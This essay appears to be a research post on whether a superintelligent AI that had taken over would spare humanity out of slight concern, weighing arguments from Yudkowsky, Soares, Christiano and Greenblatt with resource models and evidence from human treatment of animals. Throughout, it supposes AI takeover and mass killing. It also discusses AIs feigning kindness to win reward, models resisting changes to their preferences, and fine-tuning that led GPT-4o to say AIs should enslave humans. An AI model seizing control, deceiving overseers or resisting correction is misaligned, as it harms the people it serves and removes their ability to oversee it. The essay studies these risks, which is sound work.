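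Another commenter defended Yudkowsky by dividing his wider case into three claims: people will build superintelligence, it won't value humans for their own sake, and it will kill them. The essay addresses people who accept the second claim but deny the third, whereas Christiano disputes the second. Yudkowsky asks readers to check whether each step is valid before moving to the next, whatever they think of the conclusion.

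The essay's original title said that superintelligences would not leave "just a little sunlight for Earth", and several readers took this as a prediction about all superintelligences. The person who had posted the essay changed the title after complaints. Someone suggested adding the word "unaligned", but the new title doesn't include it either.

The defence is fair, because Yudkowsky states clearly which argument he is refuting. Some readers were still frustrated that he kept returning to weak arguments, though another thought Soares had already given Christiano reasonable answers. The essay's narrow scope also limits how much it should change anyone's mind about the risk. A reader who thought a superintelligence had a fifty percent chance of caring slightly about humans has no reason to lower that estimate after reading the essay.

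## How strong must a faint concern be to outweigh the cost?

People can care "a little" about the same thing in different ways. One person gives one percent of her wealth to protect rainforests, another gives ten dollars however rich he is, and a third buys the greener brand only when it costs no more than the others. If each inherited a billion dollars, the first would give ten million of it, the second would still give ten dollars, and the third would give nothing.

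A superintelligence would be in the same position as these heirs, but much richer. Whether it spared humans would depend on what kind of slight concern it had, as well as how strong that concern was.

### The threshold

Suppose that apart from its concern for humans, the AI has a linear goal, which is a goal for which each further unit of resources is worth as much as the last. Making as many paperclips as possible is an example, if every tonne of metal yields the same number. Let *w* be the weight that the AI puts on human survival, and 1 − *w* the value of using everything it can reach for its other goal. If sparing humans takes a share *c* of all resources, the AI's two options are worth:

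- Spare humans: (1 − *w*)(1 − *c*) + *w*
- Let them die: 1 − *w*

Sparing humans is worth more when *w* > *c*(1 − *w*). For numbers this small, that is practically the same as *w* > *c*. If the only loss were a month's delay, *w* would have to exceed about 15 trillionths.

The AI spares humans if *w*, the weight it gives their survival, is greater than *c*, the share of its resources needed to spare them. If *w* is a thousandth and *c* is a billionth, it gives up a billionth of its resources, not a thousandth, because giving up more would gain it nothing. If *w* is half a billionth, it gives up nothing. Two AIs with almost the same concern for humans could therefore treat them in opposite ways, if *w* is just above *c* for one and just below it for the other.

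The AI would also choose the kind of human survival that satisfied it with the fewest resources. Even a strong motive wouldn't make it preserve the Earth if it thought life in a shelter was just as good. It would have to value the difference between the two more than the extra resources needed to preserve the Earth.

A weak concern might also save only some people. Suppose *w* is a billionth, spread equally over eight billion people, and the AI is moving everyone into shelters before its industry ruins the planet. Each extra day loses it about half a trillionth of the reachable universe, which it values as much as four million people's lives, so it stops waiting once another day would save fewer people than that. If *w* were a trillionth, it would wait another day only if that would save at least four billion people.

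John Clark Levin, replying to Greenblatt in 2026, doubts that an AI would kill billions of people by accident and keep the rest alive. That would take a "Goldilocks-level" preference for human life, strong enough to make the AI choose a harder but nonlethal way to disempower people, yet too weak to stop it from killing billions as collateral damage. The shelter example gives Levin some support. The AI would find a day's wait worthwhile but still leave hundreds of millions or billions of people behind only if *w* were between about half a trillionth and ten trillionths, because a weaker concern would not justify waiting even a day for everyone alive and a much stronger one would lead it to save nearly everybody.

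### A share, a price per life or a tie-breaker

The model leaves open where *w* comes from, and this matters a great deal when the AI discovers how much it could own.

An AI with a *reserved share* for humans would set aside the same fraction of its resources for them however much it had. This could happen if it divided its resources through something like bargaining among many drives, as coalition parties divide a budget. Yudkowsky and Soares consider such an AI for the sake of argument in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their hypothetical AI has millions or billions of preferences, one of which is for free people to get what they want, and it devotes a millionth or a billionth of the universe to that preference.

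A billionth of the reachable universe is about 20 galaxies, and a month's delay would lose the AI only a quarter of a galaxy. If the drive that favoured humans had a billionth share, the whole loss could come out of its 20 galaxies. The AI's other drives would then lose nothing, and nearly all of the 20 would be left.

An AI could instead place a *fixed value on each life*. A commenter on the Redwood Research version of Greenblatt's notes gives an example in which the AI counts a human death as −1 and what it can do with a star as +1,000. Killing eight billion people would then be as bad, to the AI, as losing eight million stars. The commenter concludes that the AI would accept slower industrial growth to keep people alive, but would give them only what they needed to live, and perhaps to be happy.

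An AI with these values would certainly give up the solar system for humanity, or even for a town of 1,001 people, but it would not accept much delay. Roughly 10²¹ stars are within reach, so losing one part in ten billion of them means losing 100 billion stars, over 12,000 times the eight million at which the AI values humanity. It would lose eight million stars in about 23 minutes of delay. To wait a month, the AI would have to value each person at about two stars rather than a thousandth of one.

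If the same AI could never leave the Milky Way, its main loss from waiting would be the fuel that stars burn in the meantime, or about 20 stars' worth a year in a galaxy of 100 billion stars like the Sun. It could wait 400,000 years before that loss exceeded the value it placed on humanity. It would care about people just as much in both cases, and only the amount of resources within its reach would differ.

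The weakest form of concern is a *tie-breaker*, which makes a difference only when sparing humans takes no resources. One commenter on Redwood Research's notes expects most AIs to have at least this much concern, because humans are so prominent in their training data. These AIs would choose a world with humans over an otherwise identical world without them. But they would never face that choice, because even leaving a gap in a Dyson swarm to let sunlight reach Earth would mean giving up some energy.

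The commenter estimates how much computation humans would displace. If a kilogram of matter could perform 10³⁵ operations a second, and each person needed 8,000 kilograms to live in minimal comfort, the AI would forgo about 10³⁹ operations for every second it kept one person alive. All of today's computers together would need about three billion years to perform that many. The commenter thinks this rules out keeping people alive in their bodies.

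The absolute cost of sparing humans is enough to stop an AI that cares about them only as a tie-breaker, but it doesn't matter to an AI that reserves a share of its resources for them. Eight thousand kilograms for each of eight billion people is about 3 parts in 10¹⁷ of the Sun's mass.

### Does caring slightly mean giving up a slight share?

Defenders of the argument often infer that an AI that cares slightly about humans would give up a slight share of its resources for them. A commenter on Redwood Research's notes calls this inference a fallacy. Suppose the AI had to give up one galaxy to preserve the Earth. Even if that were only a billionth of the galaxies it could reach, it would still be a hundred billion stars, and the AI could do a lot with them.

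The commenter compares this to buying fruit. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than giving apples one percent of the pantry, because a hundred peaches are worth $500 to them, while 99 peaches and an apple are worth $495.05. Wanting some variety might not change this, because a person whose tenth-favourite fruit is apples might be content with their top five. The commenter concludes that small motives make no difference by default, and that they would matter only if an AI had some extra machinery, such as a strong taste for variety.

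The comparison works for an AI that simply adds up value and cares less about the Earth than about a galaxy. But it assumes that the shopper's apple is worth less than the peach it replaces. An AI could care very little about humanity compared with the whole universe and still care more about humanity than about one galaxy.

Greenblatt replies that he uses slight caring to mean caring enough to spend between a trillionth and a billionth of one's resources, and that he is not assuming diminishing returns or a love of variety. He calls the commenter's version a "slight preference" and agrees that the scale of the universe could outweigh it. He also agrees that an AI that cared only about how matter ends up arranged would not keep humans alive, since it would have no reason to favour whoever was using the matter first.

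This answers the charge of fallacy, but it makes the argument's third step harder to establish. The step now requires an AI that would give up resources on a cosmic scale for human survival. Evidence that an AI prefers that people live is not enough, because an AI would also have that preference if it cared about people only enough to break ties between otherwise equal options.

What an AI chooses when someone asks it a quick question could be especially misleading. The commenter imagines a language model that can replace each galaxy with something else, and that usually, though not always, picks what it values most. The chance that it picks a preserved Earth is

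*P*(Earth) = *e*^*u*(Earth) / Σ *e*^*u*(option)

where *u* is how much the model values an option and the sum runs over all the options. Say this comes to one in a hundred. If a single choice settled each galaxy's fate, the model would create about 200 million preserved Earths among 20 billion galaxies. But suppose each replacement takes ten steps, and at every step the model chooses afresh whether to continue. The chance of finishing a preserved Earth is then one in a hundred multiplied by itself ten times, or 10⁻²⁰, and the model would almost certainly never finish one. An AI that stuck to its plans would not have this problem, but it would have to commit itself to preserving the Earth in the first place.

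The commenters also disagreed with Greenblatt about which kind of concern a superintelligence would have. One accepted that a reserved share describes some human behaviour well, and also minds made up of many bargaining parts, but thought it a poor fit for AIs trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. Another thought it "absolutely bonkers" to expect a superintelligence to show scope insensitivity, the human tendency to care hardly more about a large quantity of something than about a small one. The commenter argued that an AI that treated quantities this way in general would be bad at many tasks.

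Insensitivity to scale would be a serious handicap if it affected how an AI planned. But an AI's ultimate goals can be insensitive to scale while it still calculates accurately how to achieve them. Similarly, the manager of a university's endowment might count every dollar even though the charter reserves one percent for scholarships. Greenblatt claimed only that a superintelligence would plausibly have some preferences that didn't grow in proportion to resources, or that concerned more than the final arrangement of matter.

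If small motives count, so do small motives to do something else with the Earth. The first commenter suggests that an AI might want to fill the planet with intelligent life, restore its ecosystems or make it beautiful, in ways that would kill everyone. In the threshold model, the concern for humans would then have to outweigh any such wish as well as the delay. Greenblatt points out that an AI could usually satisfy both motives by keeping people alive somewhere else while it remade the Earth, giving up very little to do so.

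### How impatience raises the threshold

All the estimates so far of what the AI would lose by sparing humans assume that it doesn't mind when it gets its resources. An impatient AI would mind a delay even if it lost no galaxies.

Suppose that resources lose a fraction *r* of their value to the AI for every year it has to wait. Putting off all its plans by *t* years multiplies their value by *e*^(−*rt*), so for short delays it loses about *rt*. The loss from cosmic expansion comes on top of this, but even slight impatience soon exceeds it:

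| Value lost per year of waiting | Cost of a month's delay, and so the *w* needed |
|---|---|
| None | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| A millionth of 1 percent | 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.001 percent | 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 percent | 8.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5 percent | 4.2 × 10⁻³ |

To be willing to wait a month, an AI that discounted the future by one percent a year would need to care about humans more than 50 million times as much as a perfectly patient AI would need to. A human investor with that discount rate would be considered very patient.

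Greenblatt says in the Redwood Research notes that very weak motives would fail if the AI lost much more than a millionth of what it valued by waiting a month. A concern that made up only a billionth of what the AI valued would fail at a much smaller loss. An AI with that little concern would accept the delay only if it valued resources 58 million years away at least half as much as resources today.

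Greenblatt adds that most kinds of impatience would make a takeover less likely, because an impatient AI has less to gain from power it will get years later and more reason to accept a deal from humans now. This is true of very impatient AIs. If a takeover took five years and the AI valued resources half as much with each year of delay, only 3 percent of their value would remain. But if their value fell by one percent a year, about 95 percent would remain. That AI would still want to take over, and it would be far too impatient to spare humans out of a tiny concern.

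An AI could also act impatiently without preferring early rewards. If it thought it had a one in a thousand chance of losing everything each year until it spread to other stars, a month's delay would reduce its expected gain by about 0.008%. To accept that delay for humans' sake, it would have to care about them several million times as much as an AI that thought it was safe.

### How diminishing returns lower it

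An AI has diminishing returns when each further unit of resources adds less value than the one before. The last billionth of the universe then adds much less than a billionth of the total value, so a weaker concern for humans is enough for the AI to spare them.

The effect can be enormous. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal to train AIs so that modest payments would satisfy them, recommends a formula in which the value of wealth *R* is

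*u*(*R*) = 1 − *e*^(−α*R*)

The value can never exceed 1, and the constant α determines how fast it approaches 1. With the paper's main example of α = 0.01 per dollar, the AI gets more than 99.99 percent of the maximum value from its first $1,000. Giving up a billionth of the universe, or even nearly all of it, would make no noticeable difference to the AI, so practically any concern for humans above zero would be enough for it to spare them.

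An AI that was so easily satisfied might never attempt a takeover, because it would prefer a 51 percent chance of $394 to a 50 percent chance of controlling the universe. But *Risk-Averse AIs* accepts that an extremely powerful AI might be so sure of winning that no payment humans promised could compete. That AI could take over even if it gained very little, and a very faint concern for humans could then be enough for it to spare everyone.

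Returns might also diminish more gently. Suppose every doubling of its resources is worth the same to the AI. Going from one star to 10²¹ stars takes about 70 doublings, and an AI that loses a share *c* of its resources loses *c*/0.69 of a doubling, however much it owns. A month's delay would lose it about 20 trillionths of a doubling. If the AI valued humanity at a billionth of a doubling, it would accept the delay whether it could reach one galaxy or 20 billion. With this kind of goal, a fixed value for human lives would work like a reserved share, and a larger universe would not make the delay outweigh it.

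However, some of the AI's goals might have diminishing returns while others did not. In Yudkowsky's example of an AI with a hundred goals, the one insatiable goal would not necessarily lead the AI to kill everyone. If that goal made up one percent of what the AI cared about and the others already had all they could use, losing a share *c* of its resources would mean losing only *c*/100 of what it valued, so a hundredth as much concern for humans would be enough for it to spare them.

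However, the insatiable goal might not stay at one percent. If each star added a fixed amount to its value, the goal could be minor while the AI had only the Sun but outweigh everything else once the AI could reach 10²¹ stars. The threshold would then return to about *c*.

Some people also hope that a faint concern for humans would start to affect what the AI does once it had all the resources its other goals could use, because it could then use the rest to help people. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that this would require an AI that had the full range of human values but gave them little weight. They think an AI with partly human values would be more likely to have only fragments of that range.

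### Would the AI do the calculation?

An AI could care enough to spare humans and still never get round to it. Greenblatt considers this plausible but unlikely. He thinks an AI already running a vast industrial expansion might be better than people at acting on tiny priorities. If the AI stopped everything for an hour to decide what to do about humans, it would lose one 50,000th of a billionth of the reachable universe, so the time spent thinking would certainly not be the obstacle.

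Levin is less confident that a rogue AI would reason like this at all. Levin says that when today's AIs defy people, they have usually slipped into a hallucinatory, psychotic or deliberately malicious persona, and are not calculating how many future galaxies they would give up. Levin expects some of the same in more advanced systems. For example, one might run a physics experiment whose results upset its whole picture of the world, and then set out to kill everyone even if it had to sacrifice and risk a great deal.

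A superintelligence would presumably make fewer mistakes than today's models, because developers select for ability and an AI that often acted irrationally would fail at its work. But this selection only works on mistakes large enough to noticeably affect performance. If a billionth of an AI's concern were for humans and it forgot to act on that concern, it would lose at most a billionth of what it valued, and its performance at everything else would look the same.

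## Do humans show that slight kindness is common?

Humans are the only intelligent species we have observed, so any estimate of how often powerful minds care about weaker ones has to start with them. Christiano reasoned from humans in a 2023 comment on Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. He thinks humans would together devote much more than a millionth of their resources to what weaker creatures want, not counting anything they would do because they enjoy seeing cows in a field.

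These fractions are easier to judge in money. World income is a little over $100 trillion a year, so a millionth is about $100 million, a billionth about $100,000 and a trillionth about $100. The American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals, one charity that mostly helps dogs and cats, takes in more than $300 million a year, or about three millionths of world income. Human kindness would fall below a trillionth only if all eight billion people together spent less than about $100 a year on weaker creatures.

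Christiano understood Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90 percent sure that an AI's kindness would fall below a trillionth. He found this surprising because it would make AIs a million times less kind than humans, the only example anyone can check. Soares replied that he hadn't really tried to quantify his confidence and wasn't sure he would go above 90 percent.

Simple arithmetic shows how a messy mind could end up with a little kindness, as Christiano expects. Suppose a mind has a thousand equally strong preferences, and each independently has a one in a thousand chance of being kind. The chance that at least one is kind is

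1 − (1 − 1/1000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent

If a mind had a thousand preferences that each controlled an equal share of its resources, a single kind one would control a thousandth of them, a billion times as much as a trillionth. Competition would hardly weed out a much weaker preference either, because a mind that gives away a trillionth of what it has is at almost no disadvantage. The weak point is the assumption that the preferences form independently. If the same training shapes all thousand, they might all lack kindness for the same reason, so having many preferences would not make a kind one more likely.

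### Could humans be a fluke?

Humans might be making a mistake when they pick out kindness, a trait they happen to have, and ask whether other minds share it. They would be like a marksman who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the hole. Christiano agrees that it would be a mistake to reason that AIs will probably like art because humans do, since people would have chosen that question because of a human peculiarity. But any species about to build a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI would kill it, even if that species had no kindness.

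Soares accepts part of this reply. He thinks it could work for a crude kind of concern, such as granting weaker creatures' wishes within a budget. He is much more doubtful that it works for treating them well in the way people find intuitively reasonable, because he thinks that standard may be peculiar to humans.

One example can be stronger evidence than it sounds. Imagine someone who is 99 percent sure that only one mind in a thousand is kind, and who gives a 1 percent chance to nine in ten being kind. The first intelligent species they examine turns out to be kind. The probability that kindness is common should then rise to

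(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 90 percent

The jump is so large because humans would be very unlikely to be kind if kindness were rare. However, the calculation treats humans as a random draw from all minds, including AIs. If most evolved species were kind and most trained AIs were not, humans would be poor evidence about AIs. After reading Christiano, one commenter raised their estimate that evolved aliens would be kind to somewhat above 5 percent, but still thought there was roughly a 90 percent chance that the first superintelligences would have no kindness at all.

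Some people explain human kindness as a misfiring of care for relatives or babies, which an AI would have no reason to develop. Christiano answers that developers also select AIs for pleasing humans and appearing kind, and he thinks this could explain kindness in AIs about as well as care for relatives explains it in humans. A similar explanation is that the genome is too small to specify exactly whom to care about, so human concern spills over. But people can easily tell a cousin from a stranger, and a dangerous rival from a helpless animal, and they still care a little about the stranger and the animal. This weakens the idea that kindness is simply mistaken identity, but it doesn't show what does cause kindness. Christiano admits that he has no idea when evolved life in general would be kind.

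### Ten accidents or ten chances

Besides tracing human niceness to details of ancestry and brains, Soares argues in *Niceness is unnatural* that other traits could have done the same job for human ancestors. Yudkowsky lists particular causes of human kindness, which Christiano summarises:

- Humans needed to trade favours, but weren't clever enough to keep explicit track of favours and kinship.
- The people nearby were usually allies, so it paid to be nice to whoever was around.
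- Humans understand other people partly by feeling what they feel.
- Religion and a belief in objective morality arose for accidental reasons.
- Evolution had little time to keep shaping humans after they became intelligent.

Yudkowsky concludes that so many accidents are unlikely to happen again in aliens and almost certain not to happen in AIs. Christiano draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same list because he and Yudkowsky disagree about how the causes combine.

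Suppose there are ten independent causes and another species has a 20 percent chance of having each one. If kindness needs all ten, the species has about one chance in ten million of being kind. If any one is enough for a little kindness, the chance is 89 percent. Christiano thinks the causes on Yudkowsky's list add up, with each making humans somewhat kinder. Other species would then have different causes, perhaps more or fewer, but would seldom have none. Humans would also be less likely to be an extreme exception, because with ten equal causes the variation between species, relative to the average, is only about a third as large as with one.

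This is a good reply to the claim that a long list makes kindness improbable, but it is weaker evidence that AIs would be kind, because the causes may not be independent. Most of the causes on Yudkowsky's list come from living in small groups of fairly similar creatures that needed one another, and a mind that never lived that way could lack nearly all of them. Christiano offers other possible causes for AIs, such as training on human writing. He concedes that these considerations might lower the chance of kindness to 50 percent or somewhat less, but says that putting it at about zero "seems like a joke".

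He found one of Yudkowsky's points persuasive. Evolution mostly shaped people before they were clever, whereas developers keep training AIs as the AIs become more capable. If kindness were a serious handicap in that training, enough training would eventually remove it.

### Are humans kind in the required sense?

Soares doubts that humans pass Christiano's test. He says he might pay $5 for all the fish in the world to get what they want, but not if the same $5 could give them a future in which they grew wiser and learned the meaning of friendship. He guesses that humans who met a young alien species would likewise teach it about friendship instead of fulfilling its existing desires. An agent willing to spend a tiny share of its resources on what weaker creatures want might therefore never do so, because it would always see something better to do for them.

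Christiano replied that most people don't treat others this way. If they try to help some creatures who turn out to hate it, they try something else. He imagines aliens waiting for humans to arrive. One alien hopes the humans will let them carry on with a trillionth of the universe, while another is certain the humans will remake their society in a way as bad as murder. He thinks the first alien is more sensible, because ordinary people put some value on letting others run their own lives.

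Soares's doubt applies more easily to animals, which can't object in words. In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, a page of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that most people would happily alter parasites such as screwworm flies, whose larvae eat living animals from the inside. This limits what people mean by preserving nature, but it doesn't show that they give no weight to what animals want, since the animals being eaten would presumably favour the change.

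Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, raised a different doubt. He expects that after long reflection he might no longer favor creatures that already exist over others that could exist instead. Christiano doesn't believe that humans would collectively abandon 99 percent of their kindness this way. Even if they did, someone who began with a millionth would still have ten billionths left.

### What people spend and what they spare

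The United Nations Environment Programme's *State of Finance for Nature 2026* (2026) reports that governments and businesses put $220 billion into nature-based solutions in 2023. That is about 0.2 percent of world income, or two thousand times Christiano's millionth. But the category is broad, and much of the money protects people. UN Türkiye's example is planting greenery to cool hot cities. If only one dollar in a thousand were spent for the animals' own sake, that would still be two millionths of world income.

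The same report finds that $7.3 trillion went to activities that damage nature, over thirty times as much. The two figures are compatible because a person can give to a wildlife charity and also heat a large house, and damaging activities provide things people want much more than wildlife. But the figures also show that a budget for kindness doesn't guarantee safety. An AI might set aside a billionth of its resources for humans and still kill them with its industry, unless that budget also covered the growth it would lose by sparing them.

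People treat land similarly. By August 2026, according to Protected Planet's *Discover the world's protected and conserved areas*, countries had protected or conserved 18.45 percent of land and inland waters and 10.03 percent of the ocean. But in its 2024 report, Protected Planet found that only 8.52 percent of land was both protected and connected to other protected areas. Joppa and Pfaff (2009), in *High and Far*, compared protected land with other land in 147 countries and found that it tends to be high, steep and far from roads and cities. People mostly spare land that they would gain little by using, as one would expect if their kindness were slight. An AI with galaxies to settle might see the Earth as that sort of land.

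Most species have survived human expansion, but many individual animals have not. IPBES, an international scientific panel on biodiversity, counted at least 680 vertebrate species that humans had driven extinct since 1500, about 1 percent of those known. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018) estimated in *The biomass distribution on Earth* that the total mass of wild mammals has fallen to about a sixth of what it was before humans spread. If an AI treated humans the way humans have treated wild mammals, humanity would probably survive, but most people might not.

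The treatment of farm animals is harder to reconcile with the view that humans are kind. People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, most of them from factory farms. This is consistent with Christiano's argument, because he says only that humans won't kill cows for arbitrarily small gains, and cheap meat is not a small gain to the people who eat it.

Some of the cruelty looks cheap to stop but would cost far more than a millionth of world income to end. Hatcheries kill more than six billion male chicks a year because they don't lay eggs. Machines can now identify the males before they hatch, which adds perhaps a cent or two to the price of each egg. Germany and France have banned the killing, but most countries allow it. People eat well over a trillion eggs a year, so even at one cent each, ending the practice everywhere would cost more than $10 billion, or at least 100 times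 a millionth of world income. The killing therefore shows that human kindness is weak and patchy, but not that it falls below a millionth.

Horses were also expensive to spare. Before tractors, roughly a quarter of US cropland grew feed for horses and mules. The country had about 26 million of these animals around 1915 and only about 3 million by 1960. The population later recovered to more than 6 million, which saved horses as a species but didn't help the millions that farmers had already sold or stopped breeding.

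### Who went without

Humans have not saved every species that they could save cheaply, so total kindness is not all that matters. *Financial Costs of Meeting Global Biodiversity Conservation Targets* (McCarthy et al., 2012) estimated that spending $3.4 billion to $4.8 billion a year would lower the extinction risk of every known threatened species by at least one step on the standard scale. That was about 50 millionths of world income. For birds, the most popular group, governments and charities were providing only 12 percent of what was needed.

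The Australian government lost a bat species, the Christmas Island pipistrelle, through delay. *Acting fast helps avoid extinction* (2012), by Martin, Nally, Burbidge and colleagues, describes how biologists warned for years that the bat was disappearing and urged the government to start breeding it in captivity. The government approved a rescue in the middle of 2009. The team that went to the island found one bat and couldn't catch it, and nobody has detected another since August of that year. A captive colony would have cost a trivial share of Australia's income.

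Human kindness toward a species also depends heavily on its popularity. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast pandas, which people campaign for, with the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog, which went extinct with little public attention. One participant in a LessWrong discussion suggested that human sympathy for animals depends partly on simple detectors in the brain, such as one for faces that responds to little more than three dark blobs in an inverted triangle. An AI that had learned from human writing would be familiar with humans, but it might have no equivalent of the response that makes people like pandas.

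Uncontacted peoples are the closest human comparison, because they are few, have almost no power against a modern state, and mainly need to be left alone. India forbids outsiders to approach North Sentinel Island and leaves it to its inhabitants, who number perhaps a hundred and attack visitors. Brazil has had a policy of avoiding contact since 1987. Yet Survival International, which campaigns for Indigenous peoples, counted at least 196 uncontacted groups in 2025 and warned that half could disappear within ten years, mostly because of logging, mining and other industries.

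By the mid-1990s, settlers and ranchers in one part of the Brazilian Amazon had killed almost an entire people. The government then protected about 8,000 hectares of forest for the one man left, who lived there alone until his death in 2022. Most Brazilians would surely have given up that much forest to save the whole group, but the local ranchers wanted the land and the protection came too late. Among humans, the people willing to accept such a loss are often not the ones who decide, a problem that a single AI in full control would not have.

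A single AI would also lack the variety of a large population. The money humanity spends on frogs comes from the few people who love them. A commenter on the debate observed that humanity has included both St Francis, who preached to animals, and Spinoza, who thought people could use them as they pleased. If one person gained total power, the fate of frogs would depend on that person's concerns, and the average for the species would be a poor guide. Christiano says, however, that preferences vary within individuals as well as between them, so even someone indifferent to frogs might care a little about powerless beings of another kind.

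### When one person holds all the money

Economists have tested individual generosity with the dictator game. An experimenter gives one player some money, and that player decides how much, if any, to give an anonymous stranger. The stranger has no say. In a one-shot game the two never play again, so the stranger can't return the favour or take revenge.

*Dictator Games* (Engel, 2011) combined the results of more than a hundred published experiments. On average, players gave away 28 percent of the money. About 36 percent gave nothing, 17 percent split the money equally and 5 percent gave it all away. Nearly two-thirds of players gave something to a person who could do nothing for them, which is far more than slight kindness requires. But if an AI were as kind as a randomly chosen player, there would still be about a one in three chance that it gave nothing.

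Much of this generosity depends on what choices the dictator has. List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, gave both players $5 and gave the dictator another $5 to share. About 71 percent shared some of it. When List also let dictators take $1 from the other player, only 35 percent gave anything. When they could take all $5, only 10 percent gave, and on average they took about $2.50. Many players in the ordinary game may therefore give because they think they are supposed to, rather than because they care about the stranger's income.

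An AI that had taken over could take what humans already had, so its position would be more like the dictator's in List's last version. But in another version, both players had to work for their money first, and about two-thirds of the dictators neither gave nor took anything. People seem to respect what a stranger has earned even when they don't feel generous.

People in these games also stand to gain far more, relative to what they already have, than the AI does. A dictator who takes $5 adds 50% to the $10 they already had, while an AI that took the Earth would add less than a billionth to what it had. Someone who takes the stranger's money in List's game could still be kind enough to leave it alone if taking it would add only a billionth to their own.

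## Would training leave an AI with some concern for humans?

Whatever concern an AI has for humans will come from its training. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of mostly human writing. Its developers then reward it for answers that people or other AIs judge good, and for solving problems whose solutions a computer can check. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, and nobody can yet work out everything the model values from those numbers. Developers can therefore reward kind behaviour but can't directly give the model a kind motive.

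### Where concern could come from

A model might pick up concern for humans from the writing it imitates. A model continuing a letter from a worried father has to write as if it cared what happened to his daughter, and one way to do that well is to acquire something like his concern. Christiano gives this close imitation of humans as one of his reasons to expect some kindness in AIs.

But the same model can also continue a blackmailer's letter. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI that cared about whatever its training text mentioned would care roughly as much about Hell as about Heaven. To avoid this, the AI would have to absorb people's attitudes toward the things they write about. That seems possible, since people who write about Hell usually make clear that they want to avoid it. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AIs pick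 up preferences from their surroundings at all. They suspect that this is a human quirk, perhaps related to peer pressure and a tribal past.

Developers also reward AIs for being considerate, which makes kindness a useful strategy during training, and a useful strategy can become a goal in itself. Someone who starts walking to work to save the bus fare may come to love the walk and keep it up after a pay rise. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI's strategies could shape its terminal preferences in this way, leaving it with drives a bit like curiosity or conservationism.

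Some developers now deliberately aim to make their models care about people. Since October 2026, OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, has listed care as one of five values, along with faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and human agency. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the character the company wants Claude to have, which includes caring about the people it talks to and anyone else its actions affect.

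Both companies put human control ahead of care for humans. OpenAI treats faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, and Anthropic wants Claude to give priority to not undermining human oversight, partly because training might have given it bad values without anyone noticing. An AI that had taken over would already have violated its developer's first priority, so whether it spared anyone could depend on whether it still cared about humans after it had stopped obeying them.

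Concern could also arise by accident, as one of a great many loosely related drives. This is most likely if the drives form independently, and there is some evidence that they don't. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured the preferences of 23 language models and found that larger models' preferences were more alike. They suspect this is because the models learned from much the same text. If so, a hundred different AIs might have such similar drives that either all of them or none of them would turn out slightly kind.

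### Why a little might be as hard as a lot

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares claims that a tiny bit of concern for humans would be almost as hard to produce as full alignment. He thinks the hard part is getting the AI to care lastingly about the right thing at all. Asking for only a billionth as much concern doesn't make that part easier, just as sending a letter instead of a piano barely helps if you don't know the recipient's address.

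Christiano replied in the comments that an AI could care a little about humans in many ways, and he thinks almost any of them would do. It might care because humans created it, because it had dealt with them, or because they had once looked like important actors in the world. He pointed out that people would spend more than a trillionth of their resources on all sorts of things, such as treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He knew of no intelligent system that would reliably not care. He also denied that failing to solve alignment would mean getting no kindness, since humans developed some kindness even though evolution wasn't directed at it.

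Soares is right about concern that developers have to aim for, and Christiano is right about concern that could arise by accident, so much of their disagreement is about how many of the accidental forms would be good enough. Even if training can produce a good enough form, an AI could behave kindly without having it, or could have it and later lose it.

**Acting kind without caring.** Yudkowsky and Soares warn that an AI that acts nicely 95 percent of the time is not therefore 95 percent nice. A model that valued only its reward could give the same considerate answers as one that valued people, as long as those answers earned the reward. One commenter who thinks AIs are unlikely to be kind added that looking inside the model might not settle the matter. Researchers might find that it understands kindness perfectly, but it could use that understanding to deceive people, as a con artist does.

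**Further training.** Continued training could remove kindness, as Christiano accepts, if kindness were a serious enough handicap. How serious it has to be is easy to estimate. Suppose a model's score varies by about 10 percent from one attempt to the next, and its concern for humans lowers the average score by a share *δ*. To tell that loss apart from chance takes roughly

(0.1 / *δ*)² attempts

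A hundred attempts are enough to detect a concern that lowers the score by 1 percent, but detecting one that lowers it by a billionth takes ten million billion. Training would therefore hardly change a concern that the AI acted on only when doing so barely lowered its score.

By the same arithmetic, training can't select for such a concern either, so it would have to be a by-product or a remnant of something larger. A remnant is plausible if training gradually reduces a concern that hurts performance, because the pressure to reduce it weakens as it shrinks. But training might instead replace the AI's whole way of making decisions with one that gives no weight to people.

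Yudkowsky and Soares mostly expect that a preference for people getting what they want would not survive once an AI began examining and modifying itself, but it's not obvious why the AI would discard it. If human survival makes up a billionth of everything the AI values, then by its own standards it would lose up to a billionth of that value by ceasing to care about humans. People may stop avoiding black cats once they notice the habit, but they usually go on loving a sister even after noticing that they love her only because they grew up with her. An AI might treat its concern for humans either way.

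Mazeika and colleagues asked models to rank possible futures, including some in which the model's own preferences had flipped, and found that larger models were more averse to having their strongest preferences reversed. If superintelligences share this aversion, it would protect a slight kindness toward humans along with their other goals, including whichever ones had led them to take over.

### When bad traits arrive together

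Training that has nothing to do with people can change how a model treats them. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave hostile or harmful answers about 20 percent of the time, and sometimes answered that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers, and neither did a version trained on the same flawed code in examples where users explained that they needed it for a security class. So the flawed code had this effect only when it implied something about the character of whoever would write it.

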